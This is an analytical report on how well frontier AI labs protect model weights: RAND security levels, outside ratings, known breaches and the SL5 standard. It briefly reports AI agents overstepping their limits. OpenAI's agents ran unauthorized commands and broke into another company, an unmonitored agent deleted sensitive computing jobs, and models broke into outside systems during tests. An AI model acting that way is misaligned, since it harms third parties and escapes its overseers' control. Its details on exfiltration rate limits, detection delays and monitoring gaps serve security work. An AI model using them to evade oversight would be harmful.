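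The framework sets these levels as targets and does not certify that Google has met any of them. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration of AI research, so the SL3 target may not yet apply. SL2 is a low target for a model that could help with serious cyberattacks, because RAND did not design that level to stop insiders, let alone states. Google, too, links its plans to its competitors' conduct, arguing that its precautions do much less good if other labs do not adopt them.

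Google and Anthropic therefore both recommend SL4 for fully automated AI research. If they reached it in time, they would satisfy Hobbhahn's plan, but his colleague and the tenfold criterion both require SL5.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a bolder claim about the present. In August 2025 it stated that its security was good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. It did not name a RAND level or claim to be able to stop a state.

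### What outsiders can check

Anyone can confirm the insider amendment and the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment by comparing successive versions of a lab's policy. Outsiders can also confirm that a company holds a security certificate. Anthropic has several, including one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Such a certificate shows that auditors approved the company's security management, but it doesn't show that the company could keep out a state attacker.

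Most of the rest can be checked only with access. An inspector could verify the limit on outgoing data, the number of people who can reach the weights and the exceptions to each rule, but the public has to take the company's word. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's procedures, but the review does not cover whether the defences work. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can request one sooner, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report.

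Employees can check more, because at least 200 of them must receive each risk report in full. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the full reports, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. Limiting the number of readers lowers the chance that one of them is a spy, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading claim.

Anthropic cites legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and privacy as reasons for withholding details from the public. It marked a redaction on one of the ten controls listed in the February report. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it removed caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. It also withheld the specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring, partly because future models could learn about them from training data and exploit them.

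That is a good reason to hide a particular weakness, but a less convincing one for hiding an overall rating. RAND has already published what each level involves, and a capable state will probe a lab's defences whatever the lab announces. A low rating might encourage weaker attackers, but Anthropic already tells the public which attackers it does not expect to stop.

| Company | Attackers in scope | Attackers excluded | RAND level named | Evidence offered |
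|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, current protection | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies, insiders without access to the weights | States that target it, about ten elite non-state groups, insiders with access | None | Ten named controls, certificates, redacted risk reports |
| Anthropic, recommendation for the industry | All thieves, including top-tier states, and malicious insiders | Those bound by a credible safety regime | Roughly SL4 | None; it is a goal |
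| OpenAI | Not specified by class | Not specified by class | None | General descriptions of its controls, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Google DeepMind | Those RAND assigns to each level | Those above the level | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | None in the framework, which sets targets |
| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | States, by implication | None | The company's own statement |

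## Outside estimates of the labs' security

The labs publish no ratings on RAND's scale, so the public estimates come from outsiders. The earliest estimate puts OpenAI and Anthropic at about level 2 at the end of 2024, and the latest puts them at or just below level 3 in December 2026. No outsider places a lab securely at level 4, the lowest level that should stop a state's standard operations.

### Warnings without a rating

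In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the labs were nowhere near able to protect their weights against a state. He had worked at OpenAI until that April, so he knew one lab from the inside and judged the others from public material. The only number he gave came from Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, which had five security levels, from 0 to 4. He read the framework as an admission that Google was at level 0, although he thought Google perhaps had the best security of any lab. Google defined the scale itself, so its level 0 does not translate into a RAND level.

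The same month, The Washington Times (2024) reported on Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had talked to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. One insider told Gladstone about a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the lab's had appeared in China. The story passed through several people before it was published, so it is weak evidence about any particular lab. But the official's reasoning is plainly bad, because a state that steals a model has good reason to keep quiet about it. Gladstone's researchers were baffled that leading labs expected a thief to display the results on a public leaderboard.

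At about the same time, a former member of Anthropic's security team gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The speaker praised the people working on the problem but thought the companies had not yet solved it, partly because of their incentives.

### AI 2027's rating and polls

In December 2024, Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at WSL2. He did not claim inside access. He assumed that around 1,000 employees at such a company could interact with the weights in their daily research, and he thought a company with that many could not stop an insider, as WSL3 requires. He guessed that an established company like Google might already be at WSL3.

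The rating's accuracy therefore depends on how accurate the guess about access is. If a lab had restricted the weights to 50 people without outsiders knowing, it would have deserved a higher rating than it received.

Dean also drew on two polls at AI security workshops run by FAR.Labs, a research workspace in Berkeley. At the first, in November 2024, 27 of the 30 participants answered. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that no AI company would protect its weights to SL5 without legal pressure or strong incentives and the government's help. Five disagreed.

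These answers show what specialists expected, which is different from measuring what the labs had. People who attend an AI security workshop are also likelier than most to think AI security is poor, and they tend to have heard the same talks and read the same reports. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation *ρ*, their combined judgement carries the weight of only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

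independent opinions. With a modest correlation of 0.2, 27 people count for about four.

In the second poll, in January 2025, about ten participants estimated a 51 per cent chance that a government project with 200 top American AI researchers would contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project selected people to avoid this. They estimated a 32 per cent chance for a Chinese project. The American figure implies that about 0.36 per cent of such researchers are compromised, somewhat below the 0.5 per cent that Dean assumed for American labs.

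They also put the chance that the US government would discover a theft of frontier weights in 2027 within a month at 47 per cent. That puts a number on how little the lack of a reported theft proves. Suppose an outsider thinks it as likely as not that a state has just stolen a certain model. After a month in which the government has found nothing, the estimate should fall only to

(0.5 × 0.53) / (0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5) ≈ 0.35

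The public should lower its estimate even less, since a government that discovers a theft may keep it secret.

### Estimates from 2025

Gladstone published another report in 2025, this time on data centres. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Gladstone concluded that spies could steal or watch models at the best existing sites and that fairly cheap attacks could disable those sites for months. It thought the same was probably true of sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project. An unredacted version circulated in the White House, and TIME saw a redacted one. Gladstone did not give a RAND security level, but co-author Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites might be impossible to refit to the security they would need. If so, a lab's security level depends partly on the data centres it has already paid for.

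In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some labs were much lower. She did not say which labs were at which level, and she stressed that the estimate was her own.

She had better access than Dean, because the SL5 task force she co-led drew about 40 people from across the industry. That role also gave her a reason to stress how far the labs had to go, but it does not seem to have biased her much. Her estimate is the most generous of the outside ones, because only she credited a lab with any SL4 work.

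AI Lab Watch, which tracks the labs' safety practices, examined their security plans rather than their defences. It found that Google DeepMind's plans lacked the detail needed to be credible and that outsiders had no way to hold the company to them. Vague plans don't show that a company's security is weak, since it may disclose little, but they give outsiders no reason to raise their estimate of that security.

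### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

The most detailed public argument about one lab's security was over whether Anthropic met its own ASL-3 Security Standard. Habryka (2025) argued that it probably did not, in a November post on LessWrong, the forum he runs, titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He had no inside access and worked from the text of the policy and public facts about where Claude runs.

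The standard promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google both offered Claude in many regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too, so copies of the weights had to be in many data centres that Anthropic did not own. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had cameras there, or entry records that the owner could not falsify. If a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could alter the records or divert a new copy of the model to another machine. The team could then read the weights from a server's memory. Anthropic had published a paper on how to make such theft much harder, but most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice in data centres.

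A model is only as safe as the least secure company that holds a copy, so on this argument Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver. Habryka objected that the policy's wording did not describe what the company was doing, so readers could not rely on it, though he did not call the arrangement reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception everywhere it deployed Claude, including on clouds. He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether that meant the cloud companies could not extract the weights even on an executive's orders. Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 amendment, which had removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also called the scenario out of scope and doubted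 that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

If anyone with access to systems that process the weights counted as an insider, including the cloud companies' staff and executives, Anthropic had never promised to stop them. Habryka thought most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the others he asked had pictured 50 to 100.

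Karnofsky defended the wider meaning with a definition from the American cybersecurity agency, but then narrowed it. He wrote that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems. He didn't think that thousands of people at the partners had such authorisation. On his reading, Anthropic had still promised to stop a technician who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic could stop such people, though he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

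The remaining disagreement was about what someone can do with physical access to a server but no login. One commenter said that Nitro, the system that runs Amazon's cloud servers, gives Amazon's own staff no way into customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm, had reviewed Nitro and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting past such protections. His argument is stronger, since even the chip makers do not claim that their AI chips withstand physical attacks. A system like Nitro protects well against a curious or bribed administrator, but less well against a team that can take a server apart with its owner's permission. NCC Group's review also covered only Amazon's system, so it is not evidence about the security of Google's or Microsoft's.

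The scenario still needs an executive willing to order the theft. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, argued on social media that this would be a felony and that no gain could justify the risk to a company like Microsoft. Habryka replied with an example. Suppose that 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that stealing Claude makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. The theft is then worth 3 per cent of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1), and it pays only if exposure would cost less than 30 per cent of that value, because

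0.1 × 30% = 3%

The calculation leaves out the executive's own risk of prison, which might matter more to the person making the decision. Habryka estimated only about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. But he argued that the standard promised protection by type of attacker, with no exception for those who seemed unlikely to try.

Habryka had the stronger case on the wording. Two employees first called the threat out of scope, and one of them then put most of it back in scope. Whether Anthropic had broken the promise depends on its partners' controls, which it would not describe. Anthropic's doubts about the size of the danger seem reasonable, at least for a model that was not yet valuable enough for a large company to risk a scandal over.

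Another commenter noted that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them all of that employee's access. The commenter doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime, which the standard covered, if the standard also excused it from stopping a large share of its technical staff.

### The 2026 assessments

In 2026, policy institutes mostly described the problem without rating the labs' security. *Out of Bounds*, an August commentary by Aalok Mehta (2026) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found "deep flaws" in the frontier labs' cybersecurity practices. Mehta based his argument on an incident in which OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposed a minimum standard that would require labs to withstand OC4 attackers and would cover models they use only internally, but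 like Mehta's commentary, it gave no new rating.

On 4 December, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Vidhi Santosh Mehta, 2026) gives the rating as "at or below" level 3, which could mean any level from 1 to 3. The narrower wording fits better with what the newspaper's named source told it.

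That source was Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves. She said the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that SL-3 was well below the level needed to stop a highly capable state such as China. "We have been warning about this for years," she added. She also wanted the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

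Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. She said they could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the *Financial Times* report, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to its request for comment. Faisal mentions no defence from OpenAI and no alternative rating from Anthropic.

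Ten days earlier, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) had quoted the head of Strider, a firm that tracks state espionage, as saying that large technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries. If so, a security level that stops only criminal gangs leaves the labs open to attackers they already face.

| Date | Assessor | Access | Estimate |
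|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Had worked at OpenAI | Far from protecting weights against a state; no RAND level |
| December 2024 | Dean | None claimed; assumed how many staff could use the weights | OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2, Google perhaps at WSL3 |
| 2025 | Gladstone AI | Not stated by TIME | Top data centres open to theft and sabotage; no RAND level |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Contact with labs through an industry task force | Most labs between SL2 and SL3, a few starting on SL4, some much lower |
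| November 2025 | Habryka | Public documents | Anthropic probably short of its own ASL-3 standard |
| August 2026 | Aalok Mehta | Argued from a known incident | "Deep flaws"; no RAND level |
| December 2026 | RAND, according to Anthropic | None to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |
| December 2026 | Rosen | Had studied both companies' practices | Neither fully at SL3 |

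### What an outsider can judge

Anthropic's objection is partly fair. Much of the difference between SL2 and SL3 lies in details that only an inspector could check. A reviewer without access may miss a control that the company keeps secret, or a weakness that only its engineers know about. Companies are usually more willing to publish their controls than their weaknesses, so a reviewer who relies on public material may well rate their security too high.

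The higher levels are easier to rule out. A lab that serves models to millions of customers from several companies' clouds is not keeping those models on an isolated network behind armed guards, so it is not at SL5 for them. Outsiders can't rule out SL5 this way for a model that the lab uses only internally, because the lab could in principle isolate it without telling anyone. Outsiders can see the least of these internal models, which matter most if AI is about to take over AI research.

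Anthropic's 2026 risk reports exclude from their security claims insiders with access to the weights, whom SL3 should stop, and nation-states that use novel attacks, which SL4 should stop. By RAND's definition, the company therefore falls short of a full SL3 and does not meet SL4. The outside reviews reached a similar result, so Anthropic's complaint about access does little to weaken the rating.

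OpenAI has published no comparable list of the attackers it cannot stop, so its rating depends on the reviewers and on Rosen, and deserves less confidence. A small Indian firm broke into OpenAI in September (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). This shows only that there was a way in. Assigning a security level based on the break-in would require knowing how close the intruders could have got to the weights.

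A company has commercial reasons to look secure, so its admissions of weakness are generally stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, and its claims to be secure deserve less weight. Clinton's assurance about cloud partners and the admissions in the risk reports came from the same company, but only the admissions went against its interest in looking secure. The admissions can still benefit the company, because saying it cannot stop state attackers lowers public expectations and strengthens the case for government help.

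The outsiders are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Nearly all who gave a level used RAND's scale, and the last rating came from RAND itself. FAR.AI, the organisation behind FAR.Labs, also published Thiergart's talk, in which she mentioned AI 2027. Most of these people want the labs to do more, and some work on the problem professionally. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be.

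The outsiders and Anthropic have opposite reasons to distort the truth, so their agreement that a determined state could probably break into the labs' systems is about as firm a finding as public evidence allows. They disagree over whether the labs are at level 3 or slightly under it, which only an inspection could settle. Anthropic could answer its critics by letting RAND inspect its systems, if it were willing to reveal its weaknesses to one more group of people.

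### Two years of estimates against the forecast

Dean published more precise figures for the security levels that AI 2027 gives as whole numbers. He expected the security of the leading American lab's model weights to rise from level 2.2 in December 2024 to 2.7 in December 2025 and 3.3 in December 2026. The December reviews suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are a few tenths of a level behind that forecast.

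This test is weaker than it seems because the starting point was Dean's own estimate, and the only independent checks are Thiergart's broad range and the 2026 reviews. Her range of SL2 to SL3 includes the 2.4 that his figures imply for May 2025, but it would have included almost any sensible forecast. RAND's levels are also unevenly spaced, with the attacker's budget growing tenfold between some levels and a hundredfold between others, so a difference of a few tenths of a level doesn't mean much.

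Dean's bolder predictions, for 2027, are still untested. He expected 3.8 by April, 4.3 by August and 5 by December. That is a gain of 1.7 levels in one year, after 1.1 in the previous two. He expected it only because his scenario includes a Chinese theft that brings in the US government, so two years of slow progress on the labs' own initiative are not evidence for or against his prediction.

The meaning of a level may also have changed during those two years. RAND wrote its list of measures in 2024 to stop criminals who did most of their own hacking. By 2026, a small team could rent an AI model to find flaws for it, as the break-in at OpenAI showed. A lab with the SL3 measures in place might therefore no longer stop every attacker that SL3 is meant to stop. The rating "just below level 3" may overstate the labs' security if the reviewers graded against the 2024 list. If they judged against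 present-day attackers instead, the labs have improved by more than the change from 2 to nearly 3 suggests.

AI 2027 gave the most recent outside rating of the labs' protection of algorithmic secrets, putting the leading lab at 1.5 in December 2024 and forecasting 2.4 for December 2026. The December reviews covered only the protection of weights at two companies. Google's most recent public rating is Dean's "might be" from 2024.

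## What known breaches show

The outside ratings rest mostly on documents and interviews. A breach is more direct evidence, because it shows that a lab's defences at the time were too weak to stop a particular attacker, such as a lone hobbyist. Enough is public about three incidents at leading labs to judge what kind of attacker each one required. None is publicly known to have involved the theft of model weights.

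### OpenAI's internal messages, 2023

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* story reprinted in The Star, attributes this account to two people familiar with the incident and does not explain how OpenAI noticed the breach.

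Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. If they were right, the attacker was OC1 or OC2 on RAND's scale, both of which a lab at SL2 should stop. The evidence for their belief is not public, and not telling the FBI made them less likely to find out if they were wrong.

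Their point about customer data also leaves out the algorithmic secrets that make such a forum valuable. After the breach, Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China.

The intrusion happened more than a year before RAND published its scale, so it is old evidence. Less was also at stake then. As late as June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said it would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else had the company's latest technology.

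### Google's supercomputer designs, 2022–2023

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, a job that gave him access to confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer, and he then founded his own, Zhisuan.

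Google had taken ordinary precautions. It had guards, cameras and two-factor logins, and it limited access to these designs to staff whose work involved them. It also logged employees' file transfers, and analysts and automated tools regularly checked the records for suspicious behaviour.

Google noticed Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded another, smaller batch of files. The Wire China, a business magazine, reports that an investigator questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted everything, and closed the case. Ding was in China during the call, although building records placed him in his California office that day. Three weeks later, Google received a tip that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It searched his past activity only after that tip, and found the earlier uploads, the first of them 19 months old. The FBI searched his home on 6 January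 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

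It is unclear how much the theft helped anyone. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files, though they alleged that he showed an investor a video of technology Google had built. He also needed the files less than it may seem. When the first start-up's chairman asked whether material in Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once an employee had left.

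RAND puts insiders in OC3, and SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop them, so Google's protection of these designs was below SL3 in 2022 and 2023. Getting past it did not require a skilled insider. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The case is weaker evidence of how well Google protected its weights. Prosecutors counted 2,425 pages of trade secrets, which is about 5 megabytes of plain text at 2,000 characters a page. A 2-terabyte model is some 400,000 times larger, so monitoring that missed the documents might still have detected a transfer of the weights.

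### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview was too capable at hacking for general release, so it offered the model to about 40 companies to help them fix their own software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group also used information leaked from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Its source said that the group had not used the model for hacking.

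According to Anthropic's August risk report, summarized in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers produce and rate training material, had used models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes. The company reported that the contractors did not take any model weights, reach customer data or enter its core networks.

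The two accounts are compatible. The press reports described the users only as using the model, which leaves the weights on the company's servers, although headlines said they had "leaked" it. The dates also fit, since about two weeks of access would cover the time from the launch earlier in April to Bloomberg's story.

The reports differ over who was involved, and the simplest explanation is that one or more of the contractors belonged to the forum. Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access, which may have been true until Anthropic received the tip.

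The claim that nobody took weights comes from Anthropic itself, but there are reasons to believe it. Anthropic admits to several more embarrassing failures in the same report, and ai.rud.is notes that the access ran through a vendor's environment, separate from the service ordinary customers use. The model's answers can still be worth taking, and thezvi worried most that someone had used the access for distillation, which means training another model on those answers.

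The intruders appear to have had OC1- or OC2-level skill and a foothold at a supplier. Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), found the breach ordinary and called it "supply chain 101 wearing an AI costume".

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts two lapses in the previous month that required no attacker: Anthropic accidentally released information about Mythos, then the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

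### What a weak attacker can disprove

| Incident | Who got in | What they reached | How the company found out | Attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | One hacker | Staff discussions of new technology | Not public | OC1 or OC2, if the executives were right |
| Google, 2022–2023 | An engineer with authorised access | Chip and supercomputer designs | A tip, after it had closed its first inquiry | OC3, because he was an insider |
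| Anthropic, April 2026 | A few contractors, probably with others from a forum | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | An outside tip | OC1 or OC2, with a foothold at a supplier |

A lab at SL3 should probably be able to stop an experienced criminal gang. Such a gang could have found any opening that a few hobbyists found, and would have had the money and patience to try to get further in. So each incident is evidence that the lab was below SL3 at the time.

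It does not refute the claim, because RAND's levels concern the weights and these intruders reached something else. The inner defences may have held, but there is no public evidence that any of the intruders tried to reach the weights, so those defences may not have been tested.

A single success also reveals little about how often attacks fail. The forum was dedicated to hunting for access to unreleased models, so this was probably not its members' first attempt, and other groups may have tried too. Suppose 100 amateur groups each had a 1 per cent chance of getting in. The chance that at least one would succeed is

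1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So at least one break-in is quite likely even when the defences stop 99 per cent of attempts, and a thief needs to succeed only once to take the weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats Anthropic's lapses as signs of a low baseline, yet puts the frontier labs at roughly SL3. Both could be true if a lab guards its weights much better than everything else, but RAND's levels are cumulative, and SL2 already requires the industry's best practices everywhere. A lab with ordinary failures at its suppliers therefore fits the December reviews' rating of "just below" SL3 better than a full SL3.

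Of the three incidents, only the one at Anthropic is much help in judging security in 2026, but the security drive that began in April may have closed similar gaps since.

RAND's classes describe human attackers, but some attackers may be AI agents already inside a lab. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its AI agents ran commands on the company's research computers without permission.

### Thefts that nobody has reported

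No leading lab has publicly reported the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is little reassurance, because RAND's experts thought most well-resourced state attacks stay secret.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because clumsy thieves are easier to catch. Ding was still a Google employee when he went on stage in Beijing and advertised his experience with Google's computing platform. A thief who kept quiet and left on good terms might never have prompted a tip. The known cases would involve mostly amateurs whether only amateurs were attacking the labs or states were also breaching them undetected.

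The online forum's success in getting into Mythos is good evidence that a state could have got the same access. Thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had legitimate access as well, and if 0.5 per cent of them were compromised, the rate Dean assumed for lab staff, that would be about ten in every 2,000. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got into Mythos, China already had too. That is too confident, because evidence that a state could have got in doesn't show that one did. Lindner was also talking about use of the model, which is much less valuable than its weights.

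### Whether faster detection is a sign of progress

The incidents can also be read in the labs' favour, as evidence that detection and disclosure are improving. OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion from the public, who learned of it from a newspaper more than a year later. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. In 2026, Anthropic ended the Mythos access within weeks and published its own account in August, along with failures that nobody outside the company had reported. thezvi considered the whole report a modestly positive sign, because mistakes at least as bad were to be expected and Anthropic had chosen to reveal them.

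Ranking labs by the number of incidents they disclose can mislead, because a lab that looks harder finds more, and one that publishes its findings looks worse than a competitor that does neither. Anthropic says it discloses such incidents partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

But the disclosures are better evidence of honesty and quick repairs than of quick detection. The 90 minutes began when Anthropic received the tip, and by then the way in had been open for weeks. Bloomberg also broke the story before Anthropic published anything about it.

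Other failures in the August report lasted longer. In one, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not block anything on the platforms where vendors' workers gave feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they held some 133 million exchanges. The setting that caused the failure also switched off the records that would have revealed it. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

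In another case, an unmonitored AI agent deleted many computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and staff found out because the jobs were missing. A theft of weights would not leave such visible damage.

Anthropic also found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, but only after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether the company could now affirm that there had been no others.

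The time before discovery matters because stealing weights takes time. Under a cap of 100 kilobits per second, stealing a compressed 2-terabyte model would take 19 to 116 days. The contractors had access for roughly 19 days, and Ding's uploads went unnoticed for far longer than 116. A lab probably watches its weights more closely than it watches a vendor's platform or an engineer's documents. It could show this by staging thefts of its own weights and publishing how long its staff took to notice.

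## Whether the gap can be closed in time, and at what cost

The critics' fourth premise is that state-proof security takes years to build. No frontier lab has built it, so the evidence consists of plans and forecasts, with timelines ranging from about one to four years. The timelines differ mainly over how much governments and AI systems could speed up the work.

### What takes years

A lab can give all its staff physical security keys within weeks. It takes longer to secure buildings, chips and third-party software, and to change employees' habits.

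Builders have to design a data centre for secrecy from the start, because the shielding that keeps stray radio signals inside goes into the walls, floor and ceiling. The power supply also needs filtering so that nobody can work out what is being computed from changes in the current. Gladstone warned that dozens of existing sites might be impossible to refit. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wrote that no existing site or plan could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's top-priority operation.

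Chip makers must add security features before tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory. A lab that asks for a feature later must wait for the next design. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a sealed-off part of the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, but SL5 calls for chips that can lock out the rest of the computer by themselves.

The amount of software that labs use is a security problem. Hobbhahn's colleague at Apollo Research guessed that lone developers maintain many of the tools that researchers at a frontier lab rely on. The lab could write its own replacements, but the many users of a popular tool have already run into most of its flaws. New in-house tools wouldn't have had that testing, and the lab would need extra engineers to write them, any of whom could plant a flaw on purpose.

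Vetting staff takes a long time, and changing their habits takes longer. Thiergart thought US government clearances took too long for the AI industry, which also employs many irreplaceable technical staff who are not US citizens. The colleague expected that a security team that simply announced a finished SL5 system would be overwhelmed with requests for exceptions. Employees would also have to stop gossiping about confidential work.

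### The SL5 Standard

The draft standard published by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026 is the most detailed plan for this work. Its 43 controls belong to 10 families in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security measures. Most come with notes that adapt them to a frontier lab. This first version covers only measures that a lab has to plan years ahead.

The plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. The task force aims to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let a lab switch to it within six months of deciding to. A lab would do the slow work in advance and operate normally until it had a model worth protecting at that level. The contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, although being listed does not mean they endorse the whole draft.

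The design has two zones. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the outside world, where staff and AI systems do research. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the most dangerous models and the machines that run or train them.

Under SC-7(10), the control on outgoing data, hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. To stay under the limit, a lab might release a model's answers without its reasoning. Safety researchers read that reasoning for signs of misconduct, so the lab would have to run its monitors inside the enclave.

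Under the approved-software control, CM-7(5), nothing runs in an enclave until the lab has tested and cryptographically signed it. Researchers therefore cannot type a command there, look at the result and try another, although much research on models' inner workings is done this way. They can still run untested code in confined environments outside the enclaves.

**Unescorted access, PE-2(3).** Only staff at the highest of five sensitivity levels may enter the secure area without an escort, and two of them must always be present. If each works 40 hours a week, round-the-clock cover takes at least

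2 × 168 / 40 = 8.4

people, so nine before holidays. Vetting for this level includes a long disclosure form and interviews with referees, and the lab repeats it every 13 months.

Under control SA-4, the lab writes the security features it needs into its contracts with chip makers while the chips are still being designed. Under a related control, it tests a sample of the chips on delivery, for instance to check that they reject unsigned code.

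The hardest restriction for a large lab may be that each enclave must fit in one facility, with no network link to any other. A lab that spreads a training run over several sites would have to carry most of the data between them on encrypted discs. A courier who delivers 2 terabytes a day moves as much data as a 185-megabit-per-second connection, but the sites usually need to exchange training updates much sooner than the next day.

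Thiergart and colleagues leave several large questions open, including whether private vetting can ever be good enough and whether suitable chips will exist in time. They have not set a figure for the limit on outgoing data. A lab's own chief security officer could certify its buildings, which is a much weaker check than government accreditation.

MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. These prototypes are still far from a site that can train a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, judged that on the default path labs would probably automate AI research before they reached SL5.

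### A national sprint

Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, thinks the United States should treat securing frontier AI labs as a national project. The White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year sprint covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. Like the Task Force, Nevo wants to create an option, so the government would develop the tools first and decide later who had to use them.

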